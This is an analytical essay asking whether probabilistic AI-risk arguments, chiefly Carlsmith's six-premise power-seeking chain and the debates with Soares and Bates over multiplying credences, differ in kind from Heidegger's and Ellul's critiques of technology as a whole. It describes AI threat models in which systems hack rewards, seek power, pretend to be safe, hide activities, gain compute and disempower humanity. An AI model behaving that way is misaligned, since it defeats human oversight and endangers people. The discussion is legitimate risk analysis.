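# Do Probabilities and Named Mechanisms Separate AI Risk Arguments from Critiques of Technology as a Whole?

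## Claims about technology as a whole, and what would count as leaving them behind

The philosophy of technology asks what technology is and how it affects people. In the 1950s, two of its most influential authors gave answers that covered technology as a whole. Martin Heidegger, a German philosopher, held that modern technology is fundamentally a way of seeing the world as a stock of resources. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, held that the pursuit of efficiency had escaped human control. Later critics objected that nobody could test or act on claims this general, and they called the fault essentialism. An essentialist critique derives harm from the nature of technology itself, largely regardless of the features of any particular technology.

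People who argue that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe seem to be doing something else. They name processes by which one kind of machine could go wrong. Many also state a probability, or "p(doom)", which is their degree of belief that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This may be a real break with the older critique, or it may be the same critique in engineering terms. To tell which, we first need to know what the older critics of technology claimed and what others found wrong with those claims.

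### Heidegger's enframing

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger starts from the common definition of technology as a means to an end and a human activity. He accepts this definition as correct, for the hydroelectric plant as well as the sawmill in the Black Forest, but thinks it misses what technology fundamentally is. His own answer begins with the claim that the essence of technology is "by no means anything technological." What makes every tree a tree is not itself another tree, he argues, and in the same way nobody will find the essence of technology by inspecting machines.

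Heidegger wants to describe a way in which things show up for people, which he calls a mode of revealing. A silversmith who makes a chalice for a rite brings together the silver, the shape and the purpose, and so lets the chalice appear as the thing it is. Heidegger calls this bringing-forth. In modern technology, people demand that nature supply energy they can extract and store. An old windmill doesn't fit this description, since its sails turn when the wind blows and the miller stores no energy. A coal district does fit it, because the coal is kept in stock until somebody wants the heat.

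His best-known example is the Rhine. A wooden bridge that joined the banks for centuries left the river as it was. Once engineers dam the river for a power station, the Rhine becomes a supplier of water power, and even the scenic Rhine is something the holiday industry keeps on call for tour groups. Heidegger calls anything that people encounter as stock held ready for further orders "standing-reserve". An airliner on the runway is standing-reserve too, because every part of it has to be ready for take-off. Enframing (*Ge-stell*, an ordinary German word for a frame or rack) is his name for the mode of revealing under which everything comes to look like standing-reserve. "Outlook" would be a rough translation, but it is too psychological, because Heidegger denies that anybody chose enframing or could simply drop it.

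People fall under it as well. A forester may walk the same path his grandfather walked, but the timber industry now directs his work. That industry supplies cellulose for the paper used in newspapers and magazines, which shape opinion. Feenberg's *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Critique of Technology* gives a more everyday example, the operating manuals people now buy for child-rearing, divorce and choosing a career.

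The danger Heidegger has in mind is therefore that people will come to see themselves as standing-reserve and lose every other way of understanding what there is. This could happen without any machine accident or injury, so counting injuries would not reveal it. He writes that human activity can never directly counter the danger, and he looks to reflection and art for a way out.

### Ellul's technique

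Ellul wrote as a sociologist and says more about institutions. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, sets out the account from Ellul's 1954 book *The Technological Society*. The book is about technique, by which Ellul means all the methods, in every field, that people have arrived at rationally and that aim at efficiency. Machines are only part of technique, which also includes police work, advertising and town planning.

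Ellul accepts that people have always had techniques, such as striking a flint for a spark. Before the modern period, they used them in narrow areas, seldom tried to perfect them, and fitted them to local custom. This changed around 1800 because five circumstances coincided: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society that could be reshaped, and a clear intention to apply technique. Ellul therefore thinks modern technique arose by accident, whereas Heidegger sees it as the late stage of a very long history. Ellul attributes six characteristics to modern technique, which a drive to work will illustrate.

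Ellul calls the first automatism. Once somebody has calculated which method is the most efficient, no choice remains. For example, a driver whose phone shows a route that saves nine minutes takes that route. The second is self-augmentation, in which technical solutions create technical problems that only further technique will solve. Cars cause congestion, which leads to signal timing and ring roads, and the ring roads bring more cars. Ellul thinks this growth continues whatever any individual wants, and speeds up because one development tends to create several new problems.

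The third, monism, is Ellul's claim that techniques form a single whole, so nobody can take the good parts and leave the bad. The usual reply is that a car is neutral, since one person can drive it to work and another can run over a neighbour with it. Ellul discusses this case and answers that the killing is not a use of technique at all, because technique is the efficient use, and that use comes with its effects. In his larger example, nuclear energy, he held that researchers could not have developed power stations without first developing the bomb.

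Ellul uses "the necessary linking of techniques" to mean that each technique has required others. Driving to work, for example, requires fuel distribution, licensing, insurance and traffic police. In Ellul's own historical account, productive machinery required new methods of commerce, these required workers and buyers in cities, and city life required urban planning and mass amusement to make it bearable. Universalism means that the same methods spread to every country and into every part of life, so road junctions look much alike across continents, and the road network determines where people shop and send their children to school.

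Autonomy sums up the other five. Ellul holds that political, economic and moral considerations no longer govern technical development. Traffic engineers, for example, judge a new road by the traffic it will carry, and their calculation leaves out a resident's objection that the town was better without it. Ellul often writes as if technique were an agent with plans. Heystee warns against taking this literally, since technique exists only in what people and machines do. But Heystee does think that it adds up to a society already out of control, and that fears of a future rogue AI therefore come late.

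### The charge of essentialism

Andrew Feenberg studied with Herbert Marcuse, who had studied with Heidegger, and he keeps much of what they taught. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg agrees that tools are not neutral and that a society's tools shape how its members live, but he objects that Heidegger's argument is too abstract. Heidegger, he writes, "literally cannot discriminate between electricity and atom bombs", since both express the same enframing. Any objection to the bomb that rests only on that concept would also apply to the light switch.

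Feenberg adds that Heidegger gives modern technology an essence that stays fixed whatever happens next in history, so people can only wait for a new age. Feenberg's 1999 book *Questioning Technology* argues that this view leaves out the specific technical choices involved in the deskilling of work and the spread of bureaucracy. A theorist who overlooks those choices will mistake the results for destiny. This brings Heidegger close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Critics now make the same complaint about AI risk arguments. Feenberg also finds "no concrete criteria for changing technology" in Heidegger or in the social theorist Jürgen Habermas, which leaves reformers with nothing to work from. He groups Ellul with them in the same essay because Ellul too thinks that technology carries a content of its own into social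 life.

Iain Thomson, who defends Heidegger, replied in *What's Wrong with Being a Technological Essentialist?* (2000) that Feenberg had treated several accusations as one. *Essentialism* in the bad sense could mean ahistoricism, substantivism or one-dimensionalism, and Thomson judges each one separately.

Thomson entirely rejects the charge that Heidegger is ahistorical, meaning that he believes technology has one essence outside history, and Heidegger's text supports Thomson. Heidegger says that enframing is not a genus with steam turbines and cyclotrons as its members. Thomson (2000) explains in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology* that Heidegger wants readers to hear "essence" as a verb, as the way things hold sway in a period. The Greeks lived under a different mode of revealing, and people may yet live under another. Thomson keeps this reading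 in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), where technology is a historical mode of disclosure. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Thomson's book *Heidegger on Ontotheology* mostly accepts the point, but adds that Heidegger may still not be concrete enough for some purposes, perhaps Feenberg's.

Thomson concedes that Heidegger was a substantivist, here meaning someone who thinks technology has a logic people cannot steer, but offers a defense. Heidegger did write that no commission of statesmen, scientists and technicians could brake or direct history in the atomic age. But he also wrote that the sending of a mode of revealing is "never a fate that compels." He called the position between these two statements releasement, which means using devices with composure while staying free to let go of them. Thomson suggests that the Amish may have managed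 this. Some of them leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls won't interrupt the household. They may live with a new device for years before deciding whether to accept it, and they have accepted electric barbecues and refused cars.

One-dimensionalism means treating all technologies as fundamentally the same. Thomson grants that Heidegger does this but calls it harmless, because it doesn't commit him to rejecting all technological devices. This shows that Heidegger wasn't a Luddite, but it doesn't seem to answer the complaint about electricity and atom bombs. Someone who accepts every device in a spirit of releasement is no better at sorting them than someone who refuses them all. The Amish do sort devices, accepting a barbecue but not a car, by asking which will build solidarity among them and which will divide them. That standard comes from their communities, and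 Heidegger's essay gives no basis for the same distinction.

In *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*, Feenberg replies that he finds Thomson persuasive on several points. But Thomson concedes that Heidegger's judgements of particular technologies are flawed, and Feenberg argues that those flaws follow from a flawed general theory. Feenberg does not reject all talk of essence. Lopes (2015) notes that *Questioning Technology* calls for an anti-essentialist philosophy and also proposes a theory of technology's essence as a social phenomenon. In *Constructivism and technology critique*, Feenberg (2000) says that he keeps the essentialists' analysis of the basic technical relation to reality and adds historical study of how people realise that relation in actual devices. His later programme, described in *Critical Constructivism*, covers specific designs and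 the public controversies over them. Li and Hu (2025) judge that the wider quarrel between philosophers who study particular technologies and those who defend Heidegger's ontology has produced little.

### Four tests

Thomson's defence does not fully answer the charge, and what remains of it suggests four questions to ask of any argument about technological harm. Neither Feenberg nor Thomson proposed them as a set. This report groups them to compare AI risk arguments with the older critique.

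- *Scope.* Does the claim tell one technology from another? This is the point about electricity and atom bombs.
- *Process.* Does it state how the harm arises, in enough detail that a reader could name a step whose absence would prevent it? Feenberg's remark about overlooked technical choices is a complaint of this sort.
- *Exposure to evidence.* What observation would count against it? Heidegger holds that the essence of modern technology was already at work in early physics. He raises the objection that mathematical physics came almost two centuries before modern technology, grants that this is chronologically correct, and sets it aside as missing the truth. If the order of events cannot count against a claim about history, it is hard to think what could.
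- *Remedy.* Does it say what to change? Feenberg's missing criteria belong here.

The tests sort claims by kind, which is what the charge of essentialism was about. They don't establish whether a claim is true. A claim that fails them may be true, and the claim that a certain make of brake pad cracks in frost passes all four but could still be false. Heidegger would have rejected the third test outright, since he distinguishes what is merely correct from what is true and was not offering a hypothesis.

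Ellul is a good test case because his arguments are better than their reputation. He is deliberately weak on scope. He distinguishes modern technique from traditional technique with some care, but he gives all modern technique the same six characteristics, whether it is a vaccination campaign or a propaganda campaign. One of these is monism, the view that techniques form an inseparable whole, so he thinks we can't keep one campaign and drop the other.

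Ellul does describe a process. Self-augmentation is a feedback loop with identifiable parts: a solution, the problems it creates, and the rule that only technical solutions qualify. He also gives a causal sequence from machinery to commerce to cities to mass amusement, and a historian could examine each step. But Ellul doesn't say what would stop the loop. He treats human intervention as an incidental cause, so he never specifies how much of it, or what kind, would make a difference.

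Ellul's theory is only partly exposed to contrary evidence. Evidence could count against his claim that earlier technical developments, not economic conditions, determine later ones, and against the claim about the bomb. Countries that run nuclear power stations but have never built a bomb look like counterexamples, though Ellul could answer that they borrowed research that had already passed through that stage. His system makes such answers easy to give. In Heystee's account, fields that stall are exceptions to a general acceleration, surviving cultural differences are remnants that technique has not yet erased, and inefficient uses of a machine are not technique. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they leave very little that could count as evidence against the theory.

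Ellul fails more plainly on remedy, since he holds that people cannot refuse part of technique without refusing all of it. Even *Confronting the Technological Society*, a sympathetic essay in The New Atlantis, concedes that his argument is at times fatalistic. It asks readers to remember the early 1950s, when the world war was recent and the arms race was under way. That context explains the tone well enough, but it does not supply a remedy.

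Ellul partly succeeds in describing how harm comes about, but he is still making a claim about technology as a whole. So AI risk arguments need more than a named process to count as a different kind of claim.

### Mechanisms and credences

The processes in AI risk arguments, three of which recur, are mechanisms in a fairly strict sense. Each has stated parts and conditions that explain how an outcome comes about, and without those parts and conditions the outcome would not come about in that way.

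Goal misspecification occurs when designers give a system an objective that differs from what they want. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, an AI told to make paperclips turns the planet into a paperclip factory. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task the measure stands for. Power-seeking occurs when a system acts to gain or keep resources, options or freedom from correction because these help with many goals. This idea rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones.

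The word "probability" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A frequency is a measured share of cases, such as the share of bridges of a given design that have fallen. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and a person can have one about an event that has never happened. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, explicitly uses the second sense. He defines the probability of an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's entire future, as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the evidence now available. He gives the example of a cave that might contain a hungry lion. If you can't tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters for deciding whether to go in, even if it happens to be empty.

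Past frequencies help us estimate natural risks. Astronomers have data on asteroid impacts, and humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk from them over one century must be small. New technologies have no such record, and Bostrom says no rigorous statistical method will give precise probabilities for their dangers. He reports that people who had studied the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement.

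A number can look like an observed frequency without being one. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. Over a hundred years, this compounds to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The calculation is correct, but the 0.1 per cent rate did not come from counting past extinctions.

Credences also have to absorb doubt about the reasoning behind them. Bostrom makes this point with a citation to work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million. If *F* stands for a serious flaw in the analysis, the overall probability is

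P(disaster) = P(disaster | no *F*) × P(no *F*) + P(disaster | *F*) × P(*F*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and that the chance of disaster if the flaw exists is one in a hundred. The second term is then ten in a million, and the total is about eleven times the analysis's original estimate. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the analysts made a mistake. The same formula can also lower a high estimate, if the flaw is in an argument for danger.

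People can assign credences to vague claims as well as to well-specified dangers. Someone could assign a credence of 0.6 to Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous, but the number would not make the claim any easier to check. A forecast of a ten per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 at least includes a date. But someone who makes that forecast already expects to reach 2100 without a catastrophe, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will survive to check the forecast. Such a figure passes the exposure test only if its author says what evidence, arriving well before 2100, would change it.

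## The case for a real break: a chain of steps with a probability on each

The best candidate for a real break with the older critique comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked as an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he splits the worry about AI into six premises, assigns a credence to each and multiplies the credences. In April 2021 this gave him a chance of about 5 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He raised that total a year later, so the original figures are out of date, but people still argue about the form of the argument.

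### Six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties at once. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. *Advanced capability* means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A chess program plans and beats every human, but it isn't an APS system, because winning at chess brings little power and the program models only the game.

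The combination matters because instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to seek power only if the system can plan and can model how power would help its plans. Whether real systems act on that reason is an empirical question. Each premise in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true, and the last column shows the running product of the credences.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence in 2021 | Product so far |
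|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
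| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains each figure. The 65 per cent for feasibility is his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He counts incentives to build a product even when buyers would prefer a safer one that nobody can make. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, there are incentives to build flammable tables. His 20 per cent of doubt about the incentives premise comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do most of the work, with no single system that both plans and has strategic awareness.

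He finds the difficulty of alignment harder to think about. Developers who select a system for its measured behaviour don't directly control or understand its objectives, which raises the figure. But the system only has to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. A system could pretend to be safer than it is, though he regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that developers will be watching for.

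If the earlier premises hold, Carlsmith thinks AI systems are likely to cause a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, because less careful developers will start using risky systems and put pressure on the others to follow. Damage on that scale is still far from the end of human control, so he gives the step to full disempowerment only 40 per cent. He gives 95 per cent to the final step, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which leaves some room for the possibility that the AI systems in charge would create a good future. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about this last number.

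In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He doesn't seem to have published new figures for the premises, as Bates noted in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the statistics of such arguments. So we can't tell which ones changed. Raising both 40 per cent figures to 57 would account for the rise, but so would many other changes. He has since criticised high-level arguments for AI risk, including his own, for their limited treatment of the trade-offs that an AI with limited power would face before trying to take more. A reader in 2026 would also want to redo the figures for feasibility and incentives, which were forecasts from five years ago.

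### What the chain gains

Feenberg complained that Heidegger could not tell electricity from atom bombs. Carlsmith's definition excludes both, since neither a power grid nor a bomb makes plans. Carlsmith makes the same distinction with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread, whereas an APS system with the wrong objectives would be working against the people who wanted to stop it.

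The definition also excludes much of AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group much more pessimistic than Carlsmith, wrote a long review of the argument, and Carlsmith answered it point by point. In the exchange, published as Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith gives image classifiers as an example of systems whose structure makes them the wrong kind to worry about. He allows some chance that many more systems will turn out to be like them.

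Carlsmith derives the harm from what capable agents do when people lose control of them, not from technology as such. Most technologies contain no such agents. He thinks the same caution would apply to new biological agents, human or otherwise, if somebody set out to make them much more intelligent than we are.

A critic can also reject one premise and keep the others. Someone who expects specialised systems to do nearly all the useful work can deny the premise about incentives, and someone who expects governments to react firmly to early failures can deny that power-seeking will grow into disempowerment. Neither critic needs a view about technology in general. Carlsmith writes that he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false. The risk wouldn't fall to zero, because developers might, for instance, build dangerous systems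 out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. He therefore treats the product of the probabilities as a lower bound and would add perhaps a percentage point or two.

The chain also makes it easier to find out where people disagree. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers for rough probabilities on particular claims, on the ground that even rough ones are better than words like "plausible". Soares worked from a shorter version of the argument with three premises. Carlsmith gives a 65 per cent chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and Soares gives 85. Carlsmith gives 35 per cent to alignment being much harder than building something dangerous but attractive, and Soares gives 95. Carlsmith gives 20 per cent to the misaligned systems then disempowering humanity, and Soares again gives 95. The products are about 5 per cent and 77 per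 cent, which differ by a factor of about 17. The disagreement about timing accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and the disagreement about disempowerment for a factor of nearly 5.

Bates found a similar pattern in a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. The 14 self-described experts gave an average probability of 76 per cent to the step in which an AI's power grows until it disempowers humanity, compared with 57 per cent for the whole sample. The averages differed by seven points or less on every other step. In both cases, then, people disagree most about whether anybody could contain a misaligned system.

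Evidence could bear on that disagreement. Carlsmith expects warning shots, failures of growing severity that people contain and learn from. Soares thinks large warnings will be rare, because few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everybody. He also thinks people would waste them. His example is the coronavirus pandemic, which he describes as a ten-trillion-dollar warning. Even after it, he didn't expect a worldwide stop to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but replied that the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, are also instructive. A series of expensive failures that people contained would support Carlsmith's picture over Soares's, and it could happen well before 2070.

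Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He concedes that the premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market. Some are also harder to check than others. We could probably recognise an APS system if somebody built one, but we can't check in advance whether a loss of control will be permanent.

Carlsmith sets aside which interventions would work, but we can use his chain to identify where each one would act. Research on controlling a system's objectives would lower the credence that alignment is much harder. Better computer security would act later, when a misaligned system needs to hide its activities and get more computing power. Because the credences multiply, halving any one halves the total, to about 2.6 per cent.

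Ellul ruled out partial refusal, but Carlsmith thinks people have managed it. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. He takes this record as a reason to think people might also correct failures in AI.

### Six uncertain numbers

The multiplication itself is sound, provided that each credence is conditional on the steps before it:

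P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and so on for longer chains. The difficulty is in choosing the inputs. Imagine two readers who agree that these are the right six premises. One is mildly sceptical and gives each premise 0.3, while the other is mildly inclined to believe them and gives each 0.7. Neither would sound extreme in a conversation about any one step. Their products are

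0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07 per cent, and

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent.

A difference of a little more than twofold at each step has become a difference of about 160-fold in the answer.

When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end figures into all six premises, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also worried that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed, and that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. Neither doubt belongs to a single premise, and he says he tried to allow for both "hazily".

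One person's uncertainty can be just as awkward. Suppose a reader thinks each of the six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and treats the steps as unrelated. Each step then averages 0.5, and the average product is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. Most of the 64 equally likely combinations give much less. The median, with three steps at 0.9 and three at 0.1, is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.07 per cent. The average is more than twenty times higher, and more than half of it comes from the single combination in which all six steps are 0.9, which has a product of 53 per cent.

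A value of 0.1 anywhere in the chain cuts the product to a tenth. A high value at another step can't offset this the way it could in a sum, because even a certain step only multiplies the product by 1.

Bates, whose background is in health economics, built an essay around this asymmetry for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The survey asked respondents for the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody invents AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work). Averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages gave 18.7 per cent. Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler had applied to the puzzle of why we see no aliens. A computer draws one answer at random for each of the six questions, multiplies them, and repeats this 5,000 times.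 Just over half of the results were below 3 per cent, and Bates's headline figure was 1.6 per cent.

This 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of odds, so it matches the average in the earlier example only by coincidence. Bates converted each of the 5,000 probabilities *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), took the geometric mean of those odds and converted it back into a probability. Very low results pull a geometric mean down sharply. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results was 9.7 per cent, about six times as high.

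In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, several readers objected to the choice. One pointed out that Bates gave a 7.6 per cent chance to worlds in which the risk was over 35 per cent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 per cent, to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure. This objection seems right. Someone who thinks a 3 per cent risk and a 33 per cent risk are equally likely has a credence of 18 per cent in the disaster, the ordinary average of the two.

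The higher figure of 18.7 per cent also looks weaker after that discussion. Bates explained there that the averages for the separate questions were also geometric means of odds. Multiplying ordinary averages instead gives 9.7 per cent, in line with the simulation. When another reader asked about removing the most extreme answers, Bates found that this raised the 1.6 per cent figure to about 7. The same 42 people can therefore appear to put the risk at nearly 19 per cent or at less than 2, depending on how their answers are averaged.

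Bates had a better argument for looking at the whole spread of results: it affects planning. Suppose a builder tells you that your house has a 50 per cent chance of fire each year if a man called Smith did the wiring, and a 1 per cent chance if he didn't. You could average these to price your insurance, but it would be more useful to find out who did the wiring, because the dangerous house needs rewiring at once and the safe one needs almost nothing. One commenter doubted that the survey could sort possible worlds in this way. One respondent might answer 50 per cent because they think survival depends on something like a coin toss, and another because they think alignment is either very easy or very hard but don't know which. The simulation treats both answers identically.

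Bates also warned that the method breaks down when the steps are correlated. The example with 0.1 and 0.9 shows how serious this limitation is. Suppose one hidden fact determines all six steps, so that either all are 0.1 or all are 0.9. Each step still averages 0.5, but the average product rises from 1.6 per cent to about half of 53 per cent, or 27 per cent.

### Whether splitting the argument biases the answer

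Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that arguments in this form tend to produce probabilities that are too low. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which Yudkowsky calls a clear case of what forecasters shouldn't do. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages, and Silver's figures would have implied at most a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas, prediction markets then put his chances at 75 per cent.

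The Alignment Forum version of *Multiple stage fallacy* grants that Trump's nomination surprised many people, so Silver's low forecast could have been reasonable in advance. It suggests the more likely error was in the probabilities for the later stages. A candidate who has won four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, so his chances in the fifth should rise.

Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky on why people make this error. He says people struggle to revise their beliefs far enough in response to a success they have only imagined, and they forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage, so not everything on the list has to happen. Carlsmith mentions the related problem that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high credence, so each extra premise tends to lower the overall probability.

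Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith directly. Anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. He suspects himself of the same fault. His quick figures for the six-premise version came to 69 per cent, lower than the 77 per cent he had reached with three premises.

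Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. In an appendix he restated his six-premise argument with three premises, then recast both versions as arguments that humanity will be fine. All four versions imply about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. But he had tried to make his figures consistent, and he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the agreement is weak evidence that the 5 per cent is sound.

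The positive versions don't satisfy Soares either, because they still assume that any one of several lucky breaks would be enough for humanity to survive. He suggests supposing instead that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, *and* alignment turns out to be pretty easy, *and* the research community tackles the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent. Multiplying them gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival, and so a 77.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Soares made up these numbers as an illustration, but none looks unreasonable on its own.

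Carlsmith replied that this version depends on humanity needing all three, which is far from certain. We might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a not very competent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. He also thinks some claims do require many things to go a particular way, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks it is right to break that kind of prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. He considers three steps close to the minimum for AI risk, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

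A pessimist can also inflate the probability of an event by listing many separate routes to it, just as an optimist can understate it by adding conditions. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* applies the same objection to these lists of routes. If somebody names six independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent.

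Bates's survey provides a rough check on how much the format matters, because respondents also estimated the probability of the whole chain directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2 per cent. At a reader's request, Bates also multiplied each person's six answers and averaged the products, which gave about 2.3 per cent. The comparison is weak evidence, because some answers were missing and a few extreme respondents have a large effect on a geometric mean. Still, a tenfold gap suggests that many people's answers about the steps don't fit their answers about the whole. Splitting the question into steps may make the figure too low, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, or people may overestimate the total until they think through what it requires.

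To choose between these explanations, we would need to know which steps have common causes, which depends on AI and the institutions around it. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking of revising his figure for full disempowerment, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people may be likely to lose control anyway. But he saw no comparable connection between how easy alignment is and either how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond.

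## The case that the break is only apparent: critics who follow Ellul, Heidegger and Jonas

Carlsmith and Soares both ask how likely an AI system is to escape human control, though they disagree about the numbers. Critics who follow Ellul, Heidegger and Jonas reject that question. Readers of Ellul say people lost control long ago, without any rogue system. Readers of Heidegger say that calculating the odds of human survival is part of the outlook that put survival in doubt. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy share the fear of catastrophe but think odds are the wrong guide to it. If these critics are right, AI risk arguments may differ from the older critique of technology mostly in vocabulary.

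### A society already out of control

Heystee defines something as out of control when it acts against human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to make it serve those interests or purposes again. Something can meet this definition without rebelling. He thinks a whole society meets it if its members organise it for efficiency and can no longer organise it for anything else, and he thinks ours already does.

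He avoids the word "rogue" because people would notice a rogue machine frustrating them, whereas they cooperate with what Ellul calls technique. Schools train accountants, physicians and factory workers to work efficiently, and most people welcome the results because efficiency seems to help them pursue their own ends. Anyone who prefers a slow, inefficient life ends up at the edge of society and doesn't get in anyone's way.

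Heystee brings three charges against Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an organisation that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. The first is that they look for the danger in a particular machine. Bostrom discusses confining an AI physically, which makes sense only if the danger has a location. Nobody can switch off or reprogram the drive to efficiency, because it isn't a definite thing in the way that even a superintelligence spread across a large network would be.

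He also says they wrongly assume that people can still steer technical development. In his view, each development answers problems that earlier ones created, so calls to pause AI research go unheeded. For example, on his Ellulian account, people developed image recognition and language processing because they had accumulated more data than they could otherwise process, not out of curiosity or for money.

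Heystee's main objection is that Bostrom and CAIS place the loss of control in the future, which implies that people have control now. Bostrom's advice to give AI human values also implies that we chose those values freely and that they support a fairly good society. Heystee wrote in 2023 that no particular machine had yet defied people in a significant way, but his argument doesn't depend on this, because a society could be out of control in his sense even if every machine worked perfectly.

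Because Ellul often writes as if technique were an agent, Heystee tries to restate the theory for readers of Bostrom. Where Ellul describes technique as acting, Heystee writes about people carrying out technical operations. He admits that he can't always do this, especially with Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous.

The restatement works well up to that point. Suppose a hospital manager buys scheduling software because it fits in more patients. Her successor can't go back, because the budget now assumes the higher number, and the doctors shorten their consultations to keep up. Everyone involved has a reason, but nobody decided that a consultation should last nine minutes. This is a mechanism in the sense used for AI risk. But Ellul also says that technique accepts no judgement from outside. The nearest equivalent is that people hardly ever overrule an efficient method for some other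 reason, which is a claim about how people behave that evidence can count against.

Some evidence suggests that societies can give up a technology they find dangerous. In *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, Burton discusses how governments acted together in the 1980s to protect the ozone layer by restricting the chemicals that were thinning it. Ellul might answer that chemists had to find substitutes, so one technique replaced another. Even so, governments first had to decide that a useful product was too dangerous to keep. Heystee mentions in a footnote that Ellul himself allowed for something like this. He thought that if enough individuals make a stand, they can change the direction of society in ways nobody can foresee.

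CAIS also considers the social process. Heystee himself notes that CAIS expects the pursuit of efficiency to guide AI development, even if that makes AI less safe. CAIS treats competition as one possible cause of a dangerous machine, whereas Heystee thinks the competition already shows that people have lost control.

He says he is willing to defer to technical experts on how likely a rogue superintelligence is and what it would do, and to take their word that the paperclip scenario deserves attention. But he objects that warnings about the future distract people from the present.

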